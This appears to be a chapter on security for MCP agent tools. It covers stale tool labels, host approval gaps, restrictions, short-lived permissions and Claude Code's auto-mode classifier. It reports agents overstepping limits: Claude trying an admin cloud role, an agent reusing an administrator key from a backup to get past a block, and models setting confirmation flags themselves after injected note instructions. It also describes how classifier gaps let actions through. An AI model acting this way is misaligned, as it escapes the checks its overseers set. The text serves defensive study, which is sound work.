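Even a careful review shows only what a tool could do at the time. The publisher may later change the tool, or the developer may connect it to a different account. A label also protects users only if the host checks it before a call and acts on it.

### How a correct label expires

The simplest change is to a tool's definition. Schneider, in *Why MCP security is different*, describes a server that offers a harmless tool at first and later returns a different description for it. The user doesn't have to update any software for this to happen, because the host gets the description from the server. He cites a 2025 finding by Elastic Security Labs that most MCP hosts didn't ask for approval again when a description changed, so the user's approval covered only the old one.

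Changes that publishers make for good reasons can also make a label wrong. If the publisher of `search_mail` adds a useful option to forward the messages it finds, the tool's label "sends data out: no" is no longer correct.

A publisher can also change a tool's code without changing its definition. The sales report tool `get_report` might make no analytics call when the reviewer reads its code. If the publisher adds one a month later, the name, description and inputs stay the same.

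Widening a tool's credentials can make its label wrong, even if the publisher changes nothing. The reviewer of `execute_sql` answered "no" when asked whether the tool can change anything, because its database account could only read. If an administrator later lets that account write, perhaps because another program that shares it needs to, the same code can erase the database. It is easy to grant too much access by mistake. In an incident Anthropic reports, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control before an automated check stopped it.

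### Storing the approved definition

Trail of Bits built mcp-context-protector to detect changed definitions. It is a wrapper, a program that passes messages between the host and a server. When a user first installs a server, the wrapper blocks all its tools and doesn't forward their descriptions. The user then reads and approves the server's general instructions and the descriptions of its tools and parameters. The wrapper saves the approved text in a local database and compares it with whatever the server sends later.

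If the server adds a tool or changes a tool's description or parameters, the wrapper blocks that tool until the user approves it, and the other tools keep working. If the server's instructions change, the wrapper blocks the whole server, because those instructions aren't tied to one tool and blocking a single tool would not keep the new text from the agent.

Blocking the tool is better here than giving it a restrictive label, because a hostile description can mislead an agent even if the agent never calls the tool.

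The wrapper can't detect changed code on a remote server because it compares only the text the server sends, and the server can return the approved definition while running new code. The wrapper can have a language model scan the tools' responses for hostile instructions, but an extra upload by the publisher's server may not leave any trace in the response. A proposed extension to MCP would have publishers sign their definitions cryptographically, which would show that the text is authentic but not what the code behind it does.

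If a server runs on the developer's own computer, the developer can install a fixed version and check that its files, including the libraries it uses, haven't changed. If the server is remote, they have to assume its code may change at any time.

In a commentary on the Trail of Bits wrapper, a practitioner objects that developers have to set up their servers through the wrapper instead of the application they already use, and that they can't easily chain it with other wrappers, such as one that keeps logs. Trail of Bits itself warns that frequent updates will tire users out. It recommends that organisations with many changing servers have security engineers review the changes centrally.

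### When to label a tool again

A program can detect most of the relevant changes if the developer stores a few more facts with each label:

- a fingerprint of the definition and the server's instructions, meaning a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does;
- the version and fingerprint of any code that runs locally;
- the account, network rules and other installation facts on which the label depends;
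- the version of the labelling criteria and of the model that applied them.

The program should put the fields of a definition into a fixed order before computing the fingerprint. Otherwise, a server that lists the same parameters in a different order would trigger an unnecessary review.

The next table gives a possible procedure. The last column matters most because the agent may try to use the tool before anyone has reviewed the change.

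| Trigger | What to do | Permission in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| New tool or changed definition | Read the new text and label the tool | Block the tool and withhold its text from the agent |
| Changed server instructions | Read them and recheck the server's tools | Block the server |
| New version of local code | Examine the differences and label again | Keep using the old version |
| Wider account, network access or audience | Recheck every label that depends on it | Apply any dangerous label the change could justify |
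| New criteria or labelling model | Label all tools again and review the differences | Use the stricter of the two labels |
| Review date for a remote tool | Ask the publisher and repeat any tests | Keep the label only if a restriction supports it |

A label that marks a tool as dangerous should take effect immediately, but one that marks it as safe should wait for a person to review it, because a missed danger usually does more harm than a few days of needless questions.

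Comparing old and new labels is worthwhile even when the new model is better overall. When Anthropic revised the automated check that approves commands in Claude Code, the new version caught about half of the test attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. A developer who replaced every old label with the new model's answer could similarly lose some correct labels. Using the stricter of the two labels ensures that dangers found by either model stay labelled.

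If a source's label becomes stricter during a session, the host also has to deal with text the agent has already read. For example, if a tool began returning strangers' comments an hour ago, labelling its next output "untrusted" doesn't remove the earlier comments from the context. The host can mark the whole context as untrusted or start a new session.

Reviewing changes to tool definitions is manageable if most definitions are stable. If publishers change a tenth of 200 definitions in a month, a reviewer who spends five minutes on each change needs less than two hours.

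### Hosts that ignore the label

In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an agent requests a destructive call, which they define to include deleting data, sending messages, moving money and running arbitrary commands. The host can ask a person before it forwards the call, or the server can send a question back through the host, which MCP calls elicitation. The researchers traced the default settings in the source code of 41 open-source hosts, of which 25 were applications and 16 were software kits for building agents.

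| Default for an ordinary tool call | Hosts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | 7 | VS Code, Gemini CLI, Zed |
| Decide from annotations | 1 | Codex CLI |
| Let a language model decide | 1 | Qwen Code |
| No approval step | 32 | Cline, LibreChat, OpenAI Agents SDK |

Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent, doesn't ask for approval if a tool's annotations declare it non-destructive and either read-only or confined to a closed set of systems. VS Code asks by default, except for tools marked read-only. Marking a tool as destructive made no difference on 39 of the 41 hosts, because they either would have asked anyway or ignore the mark.

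From the code of 1,000 server repositories, Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). They also found 168 tools that request confirmation through the host by default, but 130 of these can run even if the host can't pass the request on. Of those 130, 30 run without confirmation and 100 accept a confirmation flag that the agent's model can set itself. One server asks for confirmation before it deletes a database, but deletes it without asking if the host doesn't support such requests. The hosts Cline and LibreChat neither pass on these requests nor ask for confirmation themselves.

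Some of this happens because servers and hosts each rely on the other to check calls. For example, the developer of a server for mapping software turned its confirmations off by default because hosts supposedly check destructive calls themselves.

When the researchers paired destructive tools with the 25 applications, neither the tool nor the application enforced approval in 60.7% of the combinations. The share rose to 74.9% across all 41 hosts because none of the software kits has approval switched on. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowered the share for applications to 47.5%. These percentages count every host equally, so they don't show how often real users face an unapproved call.

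A correct label has no effect if the host ignores it. In one experiment, researchers built a test server with a tool for deleting notes and correctly labelled the tool as destructive. They connected the server to four software kits and planted in the notes an instruction to delete something the user hadn't mentioned. The models attempted this deletion in 180 runs and succeeded in all of them. When a version of the server required a confirmation flag, the models often set the flag without asking anyone.

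Yao and colleagues also calculated what would happen if every host asked the user for approval unless a tool's annotations declared it read-only or non-destructive. The share of unapproved combinations would fall to 5.4%, all involving destructive tools whose annotations wrongly declared them safe. So once hosts act on labels, which calls run without approval depends on how accurate the labels are. The share would be at least 10.6% across all hosts if the calculation included destructive tools that the researchers' keyword rules missed.

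The same change would raise the share of combinations in which an application asks the user from 32.5% to 82.6% for tools that the keyword rules wrongly flagged as destructive. As the registry census showed, many publishers leave annotations out, and a missing annotation counts as dangerous. A developer's own labels could remove many of these questions, but the application would then not ask about any danger that the labelling model missed.

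The study also offers some evidence on that point, because it used language models to decide which tools were destructive. Two models with access to the code agreed on 89% of tools, with a kappa of 0.70, and a third model settled the disagreements. Two people then judged 60 of the tools together, without seeing the models' labels. They were sure about 56 and agreed with the models on 51 of those. On the other five, the models had been too cautious, for example by labelling a tool that renames a project as destructive. But the models had labelled only 12 of the 60 tools "not destructive", so the check had little chance of finding destructive tools that the models had missed.

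Simple rules did much worse. In 40 repositories that the researchers examined in full, their rule-based program flagged only 54 of 319 destructive tools. It failed to find 131 in the code, and it found the other 134 but did not flag them as destructive.

Twelve of the 16 software kits let a developer add an approval step or run their own code before each call. That code can look up the tool's label and apply the policy. With the other four kits, the developer needs a wrapper around the server or a different kit.

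### Restrictions that make a label true

A developer can also restrict a tool so that it can't do what its label rules out. For example, the developer can run `execute_sql` under the read-only account, block network access for a tool labelled "local", or set a fixed list of recipients for a mail tool labelled as unable to send data outside the company.

Take a hypothetical tool, `mail_report`, which runs on a company's own computer. It takes a query and a recipient, runs the query on the sales database, emails the result and returns a copy to the agent. Without restrictions it deserves every dangerous label. The developer then makes three changes:

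1. The tool gets a database account that can only read, and only the columns for month, region and sales total.
2. The network lets the tool connect to the database and the company's mail server and nothing else.
3. The mail server accepts messages from the tool's account only if they are addressed to three people in the finance department.

| Label | Before | After | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads private data | yes | yes | The sales totals are confidential |
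| Brings in untrusted text | yes | no | The account can't read customers' comments |
| Sends data out | yes | no | Both the network and the recipients are restricted |
| Takes consequential actions | yes | yes | A misleading email could still do harm |

"Sends data out" becomes "no" only because the recipient list and the network rule apply together. Without the network rule, a hidden connection could still carry data to the publisher, and without the recipient list, the company's mail server would deliver the report to any address the agent supplied. Limiting the database columns wouldn't be enough either, since an agent can write a query that returns text of its own choosing, such as a password from its context.

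The labels now stay valid when the tool's code changes, such as when a new analytics call is added, but they depend on settings inside the company. They could become wrong if someone adds an outside accountant to the recipient list, or if one of the three people forwards their mail automatically.

The developer can test these settings far more easily than the code. A short program can use the tool's account to try to write to a test table, connect to an outside test address and send a message to a stranger's test mailbox. All three attempts should fail. The network test should include looking up an outside address, because the lookup alone carried the secret keys out in the `ping` attack on Claude Code. Running the program every day will catch many accidental changes before the next scheduled review.

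The restrictions belong in the database, the network and the mail server. If the recipient list were a setting in `mail_report` itself, the publisher's next version could ignore it.

For a remote tool, the developer can't restrict the publisher's network, and so can't enforce the label "local". Restricting the tool's credentials still helps. If the publisher's server holds only a read-only key to the company's calendar, new code on that server can't delete appointments. It can still copy them, so the tool should keep its label for sending data out.

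An agent may also find stronger credentials elsewhere. In a test from *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a programming agent was blocked from deleting calendar data and tried again with other credentials, including an administrator's key from a backup file. A gate in front of the operation blocked all seven attempts, whichever key the agent used. Agents seldom went this far. With no gate and only a neutral instruction file, they crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs, and the study draws no conclusions from its comparisons. Still, a read-only key on one tool offers little protection if another tool can read a file containing a key with broader permissions.

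Programming agents already use some of these restrictions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) records that Claude Code can write only to the folder where the user started it and that folder's subfolders. Claude Code also has an optional sandbox that isolates shell commands from other files and the network. VS Code skips its approval prompt for servers that run in a sandbox.

The drawback of sandboxing a tool is maintenance. Anthropic notes that each new capability needs new configuration, and that any task requiring the network breaks the isolation. Restrictions are easiest for a tool like `mail_report`, which does the same job every month, while a general shell would lose most of its usefulness under them.

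### Permissions that last for one call

Some useful tools need broad powers, and then the decision has to depend on the particular call. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, replace an agent's standing permissions with permissions that last for seconds. In their banking example, an agent that wants to pay a bill goes through these steps:

1. The agent requests the tool `send_money`, with a recipient and a stated purpose such as paying a bill.
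2. A policy engine outside the model checks the request. The policy must allow that purpose, the agent must already hold permission to read the balance, and the recipient must come from a trusted source such as the user's request.
3. If every check succeeds, the engine issues a signed token that is valid for 30 seconds and one payment.
4. A gateway compares the token with the call and forwards the call to the bank's server.

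If the recipient appears only in a transaction record that an attacker wrote, the engine refuses. ToolFence similarly checks where an input came from. AgentCap makes permissions expire, so a hijacked agent can't use one left over from an earlier task. Each check takes less than a fifth of a millisecond.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, AgentCap reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 45.6% to 5.1% for GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero for GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, the share fell from 23.2% to 8.6% for GPT-4o and from 12.0% to zero for GPT-5.4. The share of ordinary tasks the agents completed also fell, by 3 to 12 percentage points across the four settings. Each figure comes from a single run. The researchers could see the benchmarks' user tasks when they wrote the policies, but a developer has to write a policy before knowing what users will request.

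Some of the attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o aimed only at what the agent says, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others succeeded because the policy had not marked an input as sensitive or had left unlabelled the field that carried the attacker's value. Token expiry doesn't fix these labelling gaps, because when a token runs out after 30 seconds, the engine will issue the next one based on the same wrong or missing label.

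AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent, which starts at 0.8. A refused request multiplies the score by 0.7, and a normal call closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. The example policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for payments. One mistaken refusal would lower the starting score to 0.56, and the agent would then need 79 normal calls before it could make a payment. An over-cautious label can therefore block calls to other tools long after the first refusal.

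Labels on returned data can go out of date within seconds. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) describes an agent that is about to approve a transaction with a risk score of 0.46. The score is labelled as coming from a credit check, for which the limit is 0.60. But the label may be stale, and the score may come from a sanctions screen, for which the limit is 0.52. The score may also have moved by up to 0.10 since the tool returned it, so it could now be as high as 0.56, which is below the credit-check limit but above the sanctions limit.

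Either problem alone would leave the score below the limit (0.46 against 0.52, or 0.56 against 0.60), but both together would put it above (0.56 against 0.52). CAGE therefore tests every plausible label with every plausible score and refers the transaction to a person if any combination exceeds its limit.

### Claude Code's auto mode

AgentCap depends on labels that someone has written for tools, inputs and fields. Auto mode, the automated check in Claude Code, uses a language model to check most of the agent's risky calls when the agent makes them. Fixed rules still determine which calls the model checks. According to Anthropic, file reads, file searches and edits to files inside the user's project run without a check, while shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools go to the model.

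The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' outputs or the agent's explanations, so neither hostile text in a web page nor the agent's own reasoning can influence it directly. This also means it can't tell where an input came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether a search returned that name or the agent made it up. AgentCap does record where inputs came from.

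A quick first stage flags calls that look suspicious, and a slower second stage reconsiders them. The second stage reduced the share of harmless calls blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also let through more of the dangerous ones. The table compares Anthropic's results with those of an independent stress test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026).

| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
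|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 10,000 calls by its employees | not measured | 0.4% |
| Anthropic: 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 17% | not measured |
| Anthropic: 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% | not measured |
| Stress test: all 253 actions | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Stress test: the 160 actions that the classifier saw | 70.3% | 31.9% |

The 17% is based on about nine misses, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. A perfect capability label would not have prevented these errors, because they concern what the user wanted.

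The 81% is consistent with the 17%. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* explains that the stress test placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other to see whether the classifier could tell them apart. Ordinary work contains fewer such cases. Claude Opus judged which actions were dangerous, and people verified its judgements.

The published rates also separate two causes of the missed dangerous actions. Of the 142 dangerous actions, 91 reached the classifier, which let 64 through. The other 51 never reached it because a fixed rule had already treated them as safe, so even a perfect classifier would have missed 36% of the dangerous actions. Delattre and colleagues point to edits inside the project as the gap, since an agent can sometimes edit a file to get the same result as a command the classifier would have blocked. "Edit inside the project" therefore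 works like a permissive label, and it fails in the same way as SEAgent's "read" label for the page opener.

Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since the April 2026 stress test. It reports that after attacks devised with the safety company Apollo Research, the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's tests fell from 12% to 7%. However, *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which tested a later version of Claude Code, reports that file operations already allowed in the working folder are still exempt from the classifier. By 12 November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

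Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. Even without any safeguards, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the same models on average, about two in 2,160 attempts. The result is therefore good evidence that the models resisted these attacks, but weak evidence of how many auto mode would stop if a model followed the injected instructions. Willison (2026) wants more independent confirmation before he believes Anthropic has solved the problem.
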